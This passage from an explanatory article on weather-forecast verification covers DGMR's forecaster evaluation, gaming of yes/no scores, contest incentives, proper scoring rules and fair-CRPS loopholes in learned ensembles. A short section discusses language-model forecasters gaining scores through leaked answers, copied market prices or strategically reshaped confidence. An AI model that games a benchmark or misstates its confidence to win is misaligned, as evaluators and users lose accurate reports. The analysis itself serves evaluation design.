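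In the Scottish case, 93% put DGMR first, or 52 of the 56. Its lead was smaller in the other two, at 73% each. One had two bands of intense rain over northern England, and the other had curved bands of rain around a slow-moving area of low pressure. (The preprint had slightly different figures: 88% and 89% for the main rankings, and 71% and 76% for these two cases.)

These figures show how often forecasters ranked each of the three methods first, not how often its forecasts were right. A forecaster who thought all three maps were poor still had to rank one first. The BBC article *AI can predict if it will rain in two hours' time*, however, reported that 50 meteorologists had found the system "accurate in 89% of cases".

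### What the forecasters objected to

On the afternoon of 24 June 2019, intense showers were moving over Fife, the Firth of Forth and the North Sea. PySTEPS predicted rain that became too heavy over time and covered too little of the area where it fell. The UNet and the axial attention model put the rain in roughly the right region, but spread it too widely, got its intensity wrong and lost all the small-scale structure. DGMR preserved the overall outline and the individual showers, and captured the heavy rain early in the forecast, though its rain rates were less accurate by 90 minutes.

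Ravuri and colleagues report that, in interviews and comments, forecasters considered location, extent, motion and intensity, and traded them off against each other. They credited the axial attention model with "good spatial extent" but found it "too bland" and "blocky". They complained that PySTEPS made many position errors and predicted much more intense rain than actually fell. They said DGMR had the "best envelope", meaning the outline of the rain area, and thought it also captured the size and intensity of the showers best.

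They accepted some faults in DGMR in return. For the low-pressure case, they said it put slightly too much rain between the bands and found it hard to choose between it and PySTEPS. For the bands over northern England, they thought DGMR got the shape and intensity about right but lost most of the embedded showers by 90 minutes. Forecasters who preferred one of the rivals usually gave similar reasons, saying that DGMR let heavy rain fade too soon and had trouble with isolated showers. The fading is a weakness for flood warnings, which may depend only on the heavy rain.

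### What the scores showed

The table sets the scores for 2019 beside the panel's choices.

| | DGMR | PySTEPS | Axial attention | UNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSI | better than PySTEPS | lowest | better than PySTEPS | better than PySTEPS |
| CRPS, single cells | similar | similar | similar | no ensemble |
| CRPS, larger areas | strong | strong, but weaker on peak rain | poorest | no ensemble |
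| Effective resolution at 90 minutes | close to radar | close to radar | 16 km | 32 km |
| Economic value | highest | lower | lower | lower |
| Forecasters' first choice | 89–90% | shared the rest with axial attention | shared the rest with PySTEPS | not on the form |

Effective resolution here is calculated from the power spectrum. The UNet's 90-minute forecast has 1 km cells but varies only as much as a radar map averaged over 32 km squares. Its effective resolution had already coarsened to 8 km at 30 minutes.

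The economic value in the table is calculated for an imaginary user who can either pay a fixed cost to protect against heavy rain or risk a larger loss. Suppose the rain comes on 10% of days, protection costs £1,000 and an unprotected loss is £5,000. Never protecting costs £500 a day on average, always protecting costs £1,000, and a perfect forecast would reduce the cost to £100. A forecast that reduces it to £300 achieves half the possible saving, so its relative economic value is 0.5. Ravuri and colleagues repeated this for users with different ratios of cost to loss, and for three rainfall totals that the Irish weather service uses for warnings. DGMR had the highest peak value and the highest sum over all the users.

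CSI matched the forecasters' judgement of PySTEPS, but it showed no large difference between DGMR and the axial attention model. On single cells, CRPS showed no large difference among the three methods on the form. Ravuri and colleagues printed these two scores beside the maps in the Scottish case.

The power spectrum clearly separated DGMR from the two blurred models, but not from PySTEPS, which also produces realistic variation. And a good spectrum doesn't mean the rain is in the right place. When Ravuri and colleagues tested the Met Office's own physics-based model over the same 90 minutes, it had a good spectrum but did poorly on CSI and CRPS. CRPS over larger areas did reveal the axial attention model's weakness, because accurate probabilities for each cell are not enough to predict the total rain across them. Of the four models, only DGMR had both a realistic spectrum and a higher CSI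 than PySTEPS.

Ravuri and colleagues conclude that standard metrics and expert judgements are "not mutually indicative of value", which is a broader claim than their results support. Economic value and CRPS over larger areas are both numerical measures, and both favoured DGMR, as the forecasters did. A developer would have missed the difference by reporting only CSI and single-cell CRPS, but the full set of metrics in the table would have given good reason to choose DGMR without consulting meteorologists. Some later nowcasting work reports this wider set. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), for example, gives economic value and power spectra alongside threshold scores.

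The scores and the forecasters' rankings also cover different cases. The overall CSI and CRPS results represent all the weather of 2019, most of it dry, while the forecasters ranked the models only on medium and heavy rain. Selecting cases this way can itself change which model wins, so it could explain some of the disagreement. It can't explain the Scottish result, where the scores and the votes concern the same showers, but that result comes from a single afternoon.

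DeepMind released a trained version of DGMR, and other groups have used it as a benchmark. *Latent diffusion models for generative precipitation nowcasting with accurate uncertainty quantification* (2023) used DGMR as the main comparison for a new model and still called it the state of the art in generative nowcasting.

DGMR's advantage in heavy rain became less clear when it was tested on other data. On American radar data, *ForeSay* (2026) reports a better CSI for DGMR than for PySTEPS at 1 mm/h (0.367 against 0.338) and a better CRPS (0.154 against 0.167). At 8 mm/h, PySTEPS has a slightly higher CSI (0.024 against 0.022). Both values are so low that the difference means little, but Ravuri and colleagues had found DGMR significantly better at every threshold in Britain and described their own American results as consistent with that.

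### Weak points in the panel

The form included only three methods and left out the UNet, which blurred most, so the panel's only evidence about blur is the comparison between DGMR and the axial attention model. The percentages count only first places, so we can't tell from them whether forecasters thought a blurred map was worse than a sharp map with the rain in the wrong place.

The form showed only the axial attention model's most likely value in each cell, which probably hurt the model. If it correctly gives each of five cells a 20% chance of a shower, the most likely value in every cell is zero, and the map shows no rain. CRPS scored the probabilities, but the forecasters saw only the map. Ravuri and colleagues improved the model's CRPS by rescaling its probabilities, which did not change the most likely value in any cell and so left the map the same.

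They did look for a better map. Drawing a random value for each cell gave grainy maps, and adding artificial correlations between neighbouring cells gave physically implausible ones, which outside experts also disliked. The chief meteorologist chose the most-likely-value map in a pilot. It may well have been the best single map available, but a forecaster could also use a map of the chance of more than 5 mm/h, and nobody on the panel saw one.

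Ravuri and colleagues state that visual realism did not sway the forecasters. This matters because the discriminators train DGMR to look real. The evidence is the forecasters' own account of their reasoning, and people can sincerely explain a choice without knowing what influenced it. The forecasters also mentioned appearance in their comments, calling the axial attention maps "unrealistic" and saying that one "looks wrong".

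Ravuri and colleagues could have tested more directly whether forecasters were choosing by looks. They had already trained a version of DGMR without the penalty for misplaced rain, and its maps were realistic but inaccurate. If forecasters had ranked these maps above the blurred ones, the 89% would need a different interpretation, while a lower ranking would make it hard to argue that they were choosing by looks.

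All the forecasters worked for the same national weather service as some of the researchers. Removing the names from the maps guards against favouritism only if the judges can't recognise the methods. PySTEPS closely resembles STEPS, the established approach, and forecasters remarked that DGMR showed much more detail than they were used to, so some may have guessed which map was the new one. The independent chief meteorologist and the random order reduce the risk of bias, but a panel from another country, judging other kinds of rain, would have made the result more convincing.

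Ravuri and colleagues also describe the panel as a direct assessment of decision-making value, which seems too generous. The forecasters could already see what had happened when they ranked the maps, and they didn't have to issue any warnings. They were comparing forecasts with outcomes, as a score does, but with more knowledge of what matters. On shift, they would have had to decide how far to trust a sharp, detailed map before knowing whether it was right.

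The form showed one forecast from each method, so the forecasters also could not judge the ensemble or see the fault that numerical checks found in DGMR's. The preprint by Ravuri and colleagues acknowledges that DGMR's ensemble members were too similar to each other compared with those of PySTEPS, so the observed rain fell outside their range too often. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (2026) calls this problem common among radar nowcasts and measures it in its own model, where the spread of the ensemble is only about 0.43 times the typical error of its mean. Ravuri and colleagues reduced the problem by varying DGMR's random numbers more and randomly scaling the radar maps fed into it, but the panel saw forecasts without this correction.

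## Can yes/no scores and forecasting contests be exploited?

A yes/no forecast has no fine detail to blur, but changing the probability above which it becomes a yes can raise the score even though the forecaster knows nothing new. Prizes create a similar problem for forecasts stated as probabilities.

### Finley's tornadoes

Between March and May 1884, Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps issued experimental tornado forecasts for 18 districts in the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled Finley's published totals into one table:

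| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed |
|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 |
| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 |

Finley reported the percentage of his tornado forecasts that were correct, which was 96.6% (2,708 of 2,803) over the whole period. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always forecasting no tornado would have been correct 98.2% of the time (2,752 of 2,803).

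Jolliffe explains in *Playing the score* that when false alarms outnumber hits, a forecaster can raise the percentage correct by changing some yeses to noes, even choosing them at random. A tornado followed only 28% of Finley's tornado forecasts, so changing ten of them to noes at random would on average have lost about three hits and removed about seven false alarms.

Gilbert proposed two replacements. One was CSI, which later meteorologists reinvented in 1949 and again in the 1970s. The other also subtracts the hits that chance alone would produce. Tornadoes occurred on 1.8% of occasions, so 100 tornado forecasts issued at random would have scored about 1.8 hits. Taking these off the top and bottom of the CSI gives

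$$\frac{28-1.8}{28+72+23-1.8}=0.216$$

Meteorologists now call this the equitable threat score (ETS). The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley caught, 28/51, and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which he raised a false alarm, 72/2,752. M. H. Doolittle, a mathematician, devised a score that others later named after Heidke. (An earlier proposal of Doolittle's gives full marks to a forecaster who is wrong every time, as he noticed himself.)

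| Score | Finley | Never forecast a tornado | Always forecast a tornado |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction correct | 0.966 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| CSI | 0.228 | 0 | 0.018 |
| ETS | 0.216 | 0 | 0 |
| Peirce score | 0.523 | 0 | 0 |
| Heidke score | 0.355 | 0 | 0 |

All the new scores rank Finley above someone who never forecasts a tornado, but they give very different values to the same 2,803 forecasts. The philosophers Ebert and Milne (2022), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast verification*, find that there is still no consensus on how to assess forecasts of rare, severe events.

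### Why CSI rewards extra warnings

CSI removes the reward for never forecasting the event, but it encourages over-forecasting. Suppose a forecaster believes an event has probability $p$ and considers changing a no to a yes. On average this adds $p$ hits, removes $p$ misses and adds $1-p$ false alarms. The top of the CSI fraction therefore grows by $p$, while the bottom grows by only $1-p$. If the current CSI is $C$, the change raises it whenever $p/(1-p)$ is greater than $C$, which means

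$$p>\frac{C}{1+C}$$

The best policy is to say yes whenever the event's probability is above this threshold, with $C$ set to the best CSI the forecaster can attain. If $C$ is 0.25, a 20% chance is enough. The threshold reaches 50% only for a perfect CSI of 1, so anyone maximising CSI should sometimes say yes to events they think probably won't happen.

The same result appears in machine learning, where the F1 score equals $2C/(1+C)$ and so ranks yes/no forecasts exactly as CSI does. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) prove in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that for calibrated probabilities the best threshold is half the best attainable F1, which is again $C/(1+C)$. They also show that a classifier with no information maximizes F1 by predicting yes every time, which explains why always forecasting a tornado has a higher CSI than never forecasting one.

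The choice of threshold can matter a great deal. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives heavy rain a 60% chance on 50 days, 30% on 100 days, 10% on 200 days and no chance on another 650. Heavy rain then falls on 30 + 30 + 20 = 80 of the 1,000 days. The forecaster has to turn these probabilities into warnings:

| Warn if the chance is at least | Frequency bias | Fraction correct | CSI | ETS | Peirce score |
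|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.63 | **0.930** | 0.300 | 0.271 | 0.353 |
| 30% | 1.88 | 0.890 | **0.353** | **0.304** | 0.652 |
| 10% | 4.38 | 0.730 | 0.229 | 0.161 | **0.707** |

The forecaster has the same information in every row. Fraction correct is highest for the most cautious policy, while CSI and ETS are highest for one that warns almost twice as often as heavy rain falls. The Peirce score is highest for a policy that issues more than four warnings for every event. Its best warning threshold equals the event's frequency, here 8%, because the score divides false alarms by the very large number of dry days.

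Over-forecasting can also raise the score of a forecast that puts rain in the wrong place. Baldwin and Kain, in *Examining the Sensitivity of Various Performance Measures*, represent the observed rain and the forecast rain as circles with different centres. If the circles are the same size and their centres are one radius apart, their formulas give a CSI of 0.24. Increasing the forecast circle's radius by half raises the CSI to 0.30, although the forecast now covers 2.25 times the area of the observed rain.

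Baldwin and Kain found that when rain covered 5% of the map, the critical success index (CSI) and the equitable threat score (ETS) both peaked at a frequency bias above 1, meaning that the forecast rain area was larger than the observed one. This held for every displacement between the two areas, and the bias that scored best grew with the displacement. When rain covered a third of the map, ETS peaked near a bias of 1, but CSI still peaked above 1. A developer who tunes a nowcast on the CSI of rare heavy rain therefore has an incentive to make the rain areas too big.

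### Can an equitable score be hedged?

Meteorologists call a score equitable if it gives the same expected value, usually zero, to every forecast made without skill, including random guesses and constant forecasts of yes or no. In *Equitability Revisited*, Hogan, Ferro and colleagues (2010) show that the equitable threat score doesn't meet this definition.

An unskilled forecaster can expect to gain ETS by guessing. Suppose an event occurs on two days out of four, and a forecaster picks two days at random. The chance of picking both correctly is one in six, which gives an ETS of 1. The chance of picking both wrongly is also one in six, but this gives only −1/3. The other four times in six, the score is zero. The average is 1/6 − 1/18 = 0.11, whereas always saying yes or always saying no would score zero.

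The gain soon becomes negligible. Hogan and colleagues find that the expected ETS of a random forecast falls below 0.01 once there are more than about 30 forecasts, and weather services usually score many more than that. In practice, the more serious weakness of ETS is that a skilled forecaster can raise it by issuing too many warnings, as in the heavy-rain example.

Scores designed for rare events can need far larger samples. The symmetric extreme dependency score uses logarithms so that it stays informative when events are very rare. For an event that occurs 2% of the time, random unbiased forecasts have an expected score of about −0.5 instead of zero in a sample of 1,000. Hogan and colleagues calculate that bringing the expected score within 0.01 of zero takes more than 25,000 forecasts.

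The Peirce score is truly equitable, and Jolliffe notes that switching a random share of forecasts from yes to no, or from no to yes, lowers the score. But a skilled forecaster can choose which forecasts to switch. In the heavy-rain example, the forecaster raised the score from 0.35 to 0.71 by adding warnings on the days most likely to have heavy rain. Hogan and colleagues acknowledge that equitability stops only unskilled forecasters from hedging.

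Whether a yes/no score can be impossible to hedge depends on what hedging means. *The impenetrable hedge* (Jolliffe, 2008) starts from Murphy's definition, under which a forecast is hedged if it differs from the forecaster's judgement. Judgements about the weather are almost always probabilities, so by that definition almost every yes/no forecast is already hedged.

A weaker standard is still possible. The evaluator can give the forecaster a rule in advance, such as "warn if the chance exceeds 30%", and choose a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster follows the rule. Statisticians call such a score consistent with the rule. This doesn't work well with CSI, because the best threshold depends on the CSI the forecaster ends up with and so, as Wilson and Ebert point out, is hard to set in advance.

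When forecasters can state probabilities, the corresponding standard is a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to those who report their true beliefs. The best-known example is the Brier score. For a stated probability $p$ and an outcome $o$ of 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, it is

$$(p-o)^2$$

averaged over all the forecasts. Lower is better.

The Brier score is proper but not equitable. If rain falls on 10% of days, always forecasting 10% gives an average score of 0.09, while always forecasting 50% gives 0.25, even though neither forecaster can tell one day from another. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that the two properties are incompatible for a wide class of scores.

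### Who wants the extra warnings?

A frequency bias above 1 doesn't prove that a forecaster is gaming the score. In an 1890 paper that Murphy discusses, Nichols argued that more important events should justify warnings at lower probabilities. A user who can prevent a loss by spending 5% of its value should act whenever the chance of that loss exceeds 5%. In the heavy-rain example, this user would prefer the policy that warns at 10%, while someone whose protection costs half the loss would prefer the one that warns only at 60%. The 30% policy has the highest CSI regardless of which user the warnings are for.

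Baldwin and Kain reach a similar conclusion with their circles. When protection cost a tenth of the potential loss, forecasts with a bias above 1 were the most valuable. When it cost half, the best bias was below 1, and none of the accuracy scores they tested matched the users' interests. They also cite an earlier study of a city deciding when to treat slippery roads, where a forecast provider with a bias of 1.8 was more valuable than an unbiased one.

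Weather services have set warning policy with CSI in mind. Gerapetritis and Pelissier (2004), in *On the Behavior of the Critical Success Index*, looked at 77 seasonal scores for winter storm warnings from US National Weather Service offices in the eastern states. In about 85% of them, the office had issued more warnings than there were storms. According to regional advice, reducing false alarms would do the most to raise CSI. A separate regional rule required forecasters to be 80% confident before issuing a warning.

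An 80% warning threshold is too high for a well-calibrated forecaster trying to raise CSI, because the best threshold is never above 50%. Gerapetritis and Pelissier similarly object that the rule blocks warnings for storms the forecaster thinks will probably happen. The rule may help offices whose forecasters are overconfident, but it could make matters worse at those that already warn too little. It could also reduce the average notice, because the service counts a missed storm as zero hours' notice. Gerapetritis and Pelissier add that a policy that maximises CSI might not produce more effective warnings.

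### When only the winner gets a prize

A proper score gives a forecaster no reason to misreport as long as the forecaster cares only about that score. A prize for the best score changes this. Suppose two forecasters both believe an event has a 60% chance. If one honestly reports 60%, their expected Brier score is

$$0.6\times0.4^2+0.4\times0.6^2=0.24$$

If an event has a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who reports 100% has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, which is much worse than the 0.24 expected from reporting 60%. But in a contest where the better score takes the prize, that forecaster beats a rival who reports 60% whenever the event happens, which is six times in ten. If both reported 60%, they would tie, and a coin toss would give each the prize half the time.

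Against a rival known to report exactly 60%, reporting 61% would win as often as reporting 100% and would hardly affect the expected score. Reporting 100% makes sense when there are many rivals or their reports are unknown, because no one can beat it if the event happens. More questions don't necessarily solve the problem. If everyone else reports 60% on ten questions, a contestant can match them on nine, exaggerate on one, and still win six times in ten.

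In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) find that forecasters who care about beating one another should typically push their reported probabilities towards 0 or 100%, so people with well-calibrated beliefs can look overconfident. Readers who take these reports at face value will be misled, though those who understand the incentive can partly undo the exaggeration.

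Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, remove the incentive with a lottery. They first convert each forecast into a score between 0 and 1, with higher being better, for example by subtracting the Brier score from 1. With $n$ contestants, forecaster $i$ then wins the lottery for that event with probability

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1+S_i-\bar S_{-i}\right)$$

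where $S_i$ is the forecaster's own score and $\bar S_{-i}$ is the average score of the others. The forecaster's chance of winning now rises in direct proportion to their own proper score, so honesty is the best policy. In the two-person example, reporting 100% lowers the chance of winning from 50% to 42%. In a contest with many events, the organiser holds a separate lottery for each, and whoever wins the most lotteries gets the prize.

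The drawback of the lottery is that luck plays a larger part. Suppose one forecaster always knows the outcome and the other always says 50%. Under ordinary scoring, the first would certainly win after one event. In the lottery, the first forecaster's chance of winning is only 62.5% after one event and about 81% after eleven. In a field of 100 where everyone else says 50%, the perfect forecaster has just a 1.25% chance of winning any one lottery, compared with about 1% for each of the others. Large contests therefore need very many events to identify the best forecaster reliably.

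### Language models as forecasters

Researchers increasingly ask large language models for the probabilities of election results, economic figures and other events, and often compare the models using the Brier score. Testing on past events is quick because the answers are already available, but a model may have read about an event during training, or it may find a later article through a search tool. A good score then reflects memory or retrieval, which won't help with events that haven't happened yet.

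Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that leaks can be subtle. A search tool restricted to old pages may still reveal later information, for example if someone has updated a page without changing its date. The choice of questions can also give away the answer. Suppose a test held in 2026 contains only settled questions. If one of them asks whether something will happen before 2030, the answer must be yes, because a no could not be settled until 2030.

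A model can also get a good score by copying human forecasts. If a prediction market puts an event at 70% and the model repeats that figure, it gets the same Brier score as the market without needing any forecasting ability. The copied forecast may be useful, but only to someone who hasn't seen the market.

*ForecastBench*, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2024, guards against leaked answers because it includes only questions about events whose outcomes are unknown when the forecasts are submitted. Some questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Others come from regularly updated data series, such as economic statistics, and have no market price to copy. Scoring the two groups separately can therefore expose a model that relies on copying market prices. However, researchers have to wait for the events to happen before they can score the forecasts.

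Forecasters still face the incentives of a contest when the questions are about the future. A leaderboard that brings most attention to whoever comes first resembles a winner-takes-all prize. Paleka and colleagues point out that many questions in a benchmark may depend on the same event, such as an election. A developer whose model strongly favours one result across those questions could come first if that result happens, even if rival models give more accurate probabilities.

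Attempts to stop gaming can create new incentives. In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) tested how well language models judge their confidence in answers to factual questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 8 of 12 right but stated 100% confidence on eleven and 95% on the other. Oliveira started with a Brier score and subtracted up to 20 points out of 100 if a model's confidence varied too little between questions, and up to 10 more if its range was too narrow. Flash scored 41, while Claude Sonnet, whose confidence varied more, scored 88.

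These penalties can also apply to an honest model. If a model correctly estimates that it has a 90% chance of being right on each of the twelve questions, reporting 90% every time would trigger both penalties. Reporting 80% on half the questions and 100% on the rest would worsen its expected Brier score by only 0.01 and avoid most or all of the 20-point penalty.

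## Do probability scores remove the incentive?

Much of the gaming described so far depends on what the forecaster is allowed to report. A forecaster who must give one number for the rain in a cell scores best by blurring the forecast, and one who must say yes or no scores best by saying yes too often. Probability forecasts partly solve this problem because they let the forecaster report every possible outcome and its likelihood. Many developers of learned weather models now train on a probability score for this reason.

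### What a proper score guarantees

Let $Q$ be the distribution a forecaster believes in, $P$ the distribution they report, and $S(P,y)$ the penalty if $y$ happens. The score is proper if, for every possible $P$ and $Q$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[S(Q,Y)]\le\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim Q}[S(P,Y)]$$

The score is strictly proper if every report other than $Q$ has a higher expected penalty.

For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose the forecaster believes an event has probability $q$ and reports $p$. The expected score is

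$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the reported probability, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only when $p=q$, so the Brier score is strictly proper. In Wilson and Ebert's example, the forecaster who believed 50% and announced 20% would add 0.09 to the expected penalty.

The CRPS extends this to quantities such as rain that can take many values. If $F(z)$ is the forecast probability that the amount will be at most $z$, then

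$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}\big)^2\,dz$$

where $\mathbb{1}\{y\le z\}$ is 1 if the outcome was at most $z$ and 0 otherwise. At each threshold $z$ the integrand is a Brier score for the event "no more than $z$", so the proof carries over. A forecaster who believes $G$ and reports $F$ has an expected CRPS of

$$\int(F(z)-G(z))^2\,dz+\int G(z)(1-G(z))\,dz$$

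and can only make the first integral zero by reporting $G$.

For an ensemble with members $x_1,\dots,x_M$, the integral becomes

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M^2}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|$$

*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) credits the general version of this formula to a 2007 paper by Gneiting and Raftery. The first term is the average distance from the members to the outcome. On its own, it would reward moving every member to the median, as absolute error does. The second term gives a credit for spread equal to half the average distance between members.

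Propriety guarantees only that nobody can improve their expected score by misreporting their distribution for the quantity being scored. A prize for first place can undo this guarantee, as the forecasting contests showed, and so can scoring only selected cases. Propriety also doesn't settle how to rank two forecasts that are both wrong. Suppose an event has a true chance of 10%, and one forecaster says 0% while another says 30%. The first has the better expected Brier score, since the squared distances from the true chance are 0.01 and 0.04. The logarithmic score, also strictly proper, is minus the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, so the first forecaster gets an infinite penalty if the event occurs.

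All strictly proper scores give the best expected score to the same ideal forecast. Gneiting and colleagues therefore argue that training and testing on the same score matters much less for probability forecasts than for single-number forecasts. But no weather model produces the ideal forecast, and the choice of score can still decide which imperfect model ranks first.

### One shower, two ensembles

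In the earlier example, a 10 mm/h shower will hit exactly one of five equally likely cells. In one ensemble forecast of it, every member has one shower, and each cell is hit in a fifth of the members. In another, each cell of each member gets 10 mm/h with probability 0.2, independently of the other cells.

Both ensembles give every cell a 20% chance of rain, which is correct. In the cell where the shower falls, the CRPS is 10 × 0.8² = 6.4. In each of the four dry cells it is 10 × 0.2² = 0.4. The sum is 8.0 for both ensembles, and no other set of cell-by-cell probabilities has a lower expected sum. (The best of the three single maps, the dry one, would score 10.)

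The maps are very different, though. In the second ensemble, 33% of members have no rain anywhere, because 0.8⁵ = 0.33. Another 26% have two or more showers. Only 41% show what everyone knows will happen. Scoring the highest rain rate in the area, or the total over the five cells, exposes this:

| Ensemble | CRPS summed over cells | CRPS of area maximum | CRPS of area total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shower per member, spread over the cells | 8.0 | 0 | 0 |
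| Each cell rains independently | 8.0 | 1.07 | 1.80 |
| One shower, always in the same cell | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The drainage office, which needs the chance of an overflow at each drain, could use either of the first two ensembles. The reservoir operator, who needs the total, would be badly misled by the second, which gives a one in three chance of no inflow when the inflow is certain. The last row shows that area scores can't replace cell scores, because an ensemble that forecasts the wrong place with certainty still gets a perfect score for the maximum and the total.

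*Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point by imagining a separate model for every location on Earth. Each model could have the best possible CRPS, but together they would not capture how the weather in neighbouring places is related. Scores computed over larger areas, called pooled scores, test whether forecasts capture this relationship. They also revealed the axial attention model's weakness in the Met Office study.

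### Two members are not a distribution

Training on the CRPS means running several forecasts for every training example, which takes a lot of compute, so developers use very few; Alet and colleagues used two. The ordinary ensemble formula treats those two forecasts as the entire forecast distribution, so it includes random sampling variation in the error.

In the shower example, suppose a model draws two independent members for a cell, each with a 20% chance of 10 mm/h. These odds are correct, but the expected score is 2.4 per cell, or 12 over the five cells. Two members that are always dry do better, with an expected score of 2.0 per cell, or 10 in total. A model trained on this score would learn to leave the shower out, even though the score is proper for full distributions.

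The fair CRPS corrects this. The ordinary formula averages over all $M^2$ pairs of members, including the $M$ pairs in which a member meets itself at distance zero, and so gives too little credit for spread. The fair version averages only over pairs of different members:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j}|x_j-y|-\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{j,k}|x_j-x_k|$$

With two members, the correct odds now have an expected score of 8.0 over the five cells, the same as the full distribution's score. The dry forecast's expected score is still 10.

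The correction allows an ensemble with one badly wrong member to get a perfect score. Suppose every member except one equals the observation, and the last one misses by $d$. Both terms of the fair CRPS are then $d/M$, so they cancel and the score is zero, however large $d$ is. For example, if 10 mm/h fell and the two members of an ensemble forecast 10 and 500 mm/h, the fair CRPS would be perfect.

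With two members the loophole is wider, because the score is zero whenever the outcome lies between them. A model that always issued one dry map and one map with 10 mm/h in every cell would score zero on every shower and beat the honest ensemble's 8.0. The fair CRPS rules this out only if the members are independent draws, so that one member's forecast can't be set to offset the other's. Developers therefore give each member its own random numbers. Independence can still fail in practice. For example, Alet and colleagues tested their ensemble with an equal number of members from each of four separately trained models, which breaks independence, so they went back to the ordinary formula for the test.

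Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024), in *AIFS-CRPS*, closed the first loophole in ECMWF's learned ensemble. They were concerned that developers often train with 16-bit numbers to save time, and the coarse rounding makes it more likely that a member will match the observation exactly and leave the last one unconstrained. Their loss, the almost fair CRPS, is 95% fair and 5% ordinary. With two members, a stray one now adds $d/80$ to the loss, so the forecast of 500 mm/h would have a loss of about 6 instead of zero. The change also slightly reintroduces the old bias. In the shower example, the chance of rain with the best expected loss becomes 19.2% instead of 20%.

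### Do the members look like weather?

In principle, cell-by-cell training could produce the speckled maps of the second shower ensemble. The outcome depends on the model's design as well as the score.

GenCast, from Google DeepMind, is a diffusion model rather than one trained on a probability score such as the CRPS, so the question does not apply to it. It starts from random noise and removes it over several passes until a weather map remains. It is trained to model the joint distribution of all the values in a map, given the two previous maps. Alet and colleagues describe it as the first learned ensemble to clearly outperform ECMWF's physics-based one. Diffusion is slower, however. According to Nordhagen and colleagues, it usually needs 10 to 100 passes through the network for every forecast step, compared with one for a model trained on the CRPS.

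FGN, which Alet and colleagues built as GenCast's successor, trains only on fair CRPS computed cell by cell. It still beat GenCast on pooled scores, by 8.7% on average for area averages and 7.5% for area maxima, and its CRPS for single cells was 6.5% better. Its ensemble members also kept their fine detail for 15 days.

Alet and colleagues think the explanation is how randomness enters the model. Each forecast step uses just 32 random numbers, which affect the whole globe at once, and the network turns them into 87 million output values. With so few random numbers, it would be very difficult to vary the rain independently in every cell, so the easiest way to get each cell's probabilities right may be to learn how the cells vary together. They call this speculation and acknowledge that it offers no guarantee.

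When Nordhagen and colleagues trained their Nordic model, which has a 2.5 km grid, on cell-by-cell CRPS alone, it produced spatially incoherent fields. They report that coherent fields required a second term in the loss, which breaks each map into waves of different lengths and computes the CRPS of each wave's strength and position. A wave extends over the whole region, so an ensemble can't get it right by treating the cells separately.

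Their model draws four random numbers at each of 284,000 points, over a million in all, which fits the explanation Alet and colleagues give for FGN. But AIFS-CRPS also draws separate random numbers at each point of its internal grid, and its members look realistic without any wave term. Its grid spacing is about 30 km at best, so their model's finer grid may matter as much as the number of random numbers. Nobody has yet separated their effects. In *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model*, Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025) added terms for larger scales to the cell-by-cell loss of ECMWF's AIFS-CRPS and found that this controlled small-scale variability better without reducing skill.

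There is strong evidence that training on probability scores reduces blur. Lang and colleagues found that an earlier ECMWF model trained on squared error steadily lost small-scale energy as the forecast ran on, while the ensemble members of AIFS-CRPS did not. *(Sparse) Attention to the Details* (2026) measured the energy of surface winds at the finest scale in one-day forecasts. Two models that issue a single forecast kept 24% and 47% of the real energy, while the paper's own probabilistic model, Mosaic, kept 97%. In *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5*, switching from squared error to probabilistic training raised the small-scale variation in rainfall from 36% of the real amount to 86%.

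The new models tend to go wrong in the opposite direction, by adding detail that doesn't belong there:

- An early version of AIFS-CRPS drew wiggly contour lines in pressure fields that should be smooth. It predicted only the change since the previous step, so to move a weather system it had to erase the old one exactly, and small leftovers piled up. Lang and colleagues fixed most of this by coarsening the previous map before adding the change.
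- FGN sometimes produces a honeycomb pattern that matches the mesh inside its network, most visibly in humidity at high altitude. One of its training runs also gave unstable forecasts, which Alet and colleagues noticed in the power spectra and replaced.
- *U-Cast* (2026) reports too much small-scale energy in its model's temperature, wind and pressure-height fields, and systematic patterns in its errors. It suspects the same habit of predicting changes. Mosaic's developers tested that habit directly, and it raised the energy at the finest scale only from 97% to 100%, so it may not be the whole story.
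- *Xaurora* (2026), which describes another model that works by removing noise, found some of the noise left in the finished maps. Changing the random input filtered it out 12 hours ahead, but the remedy doesn't carry over easily to other lead times.

None of these faults necessarily worsens a cell-by-cell CRPS much, because the patterns are faint compared with ordinary forecast errors. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models* (2026) therefore uses spectra as well as skill scores to compare training losses.

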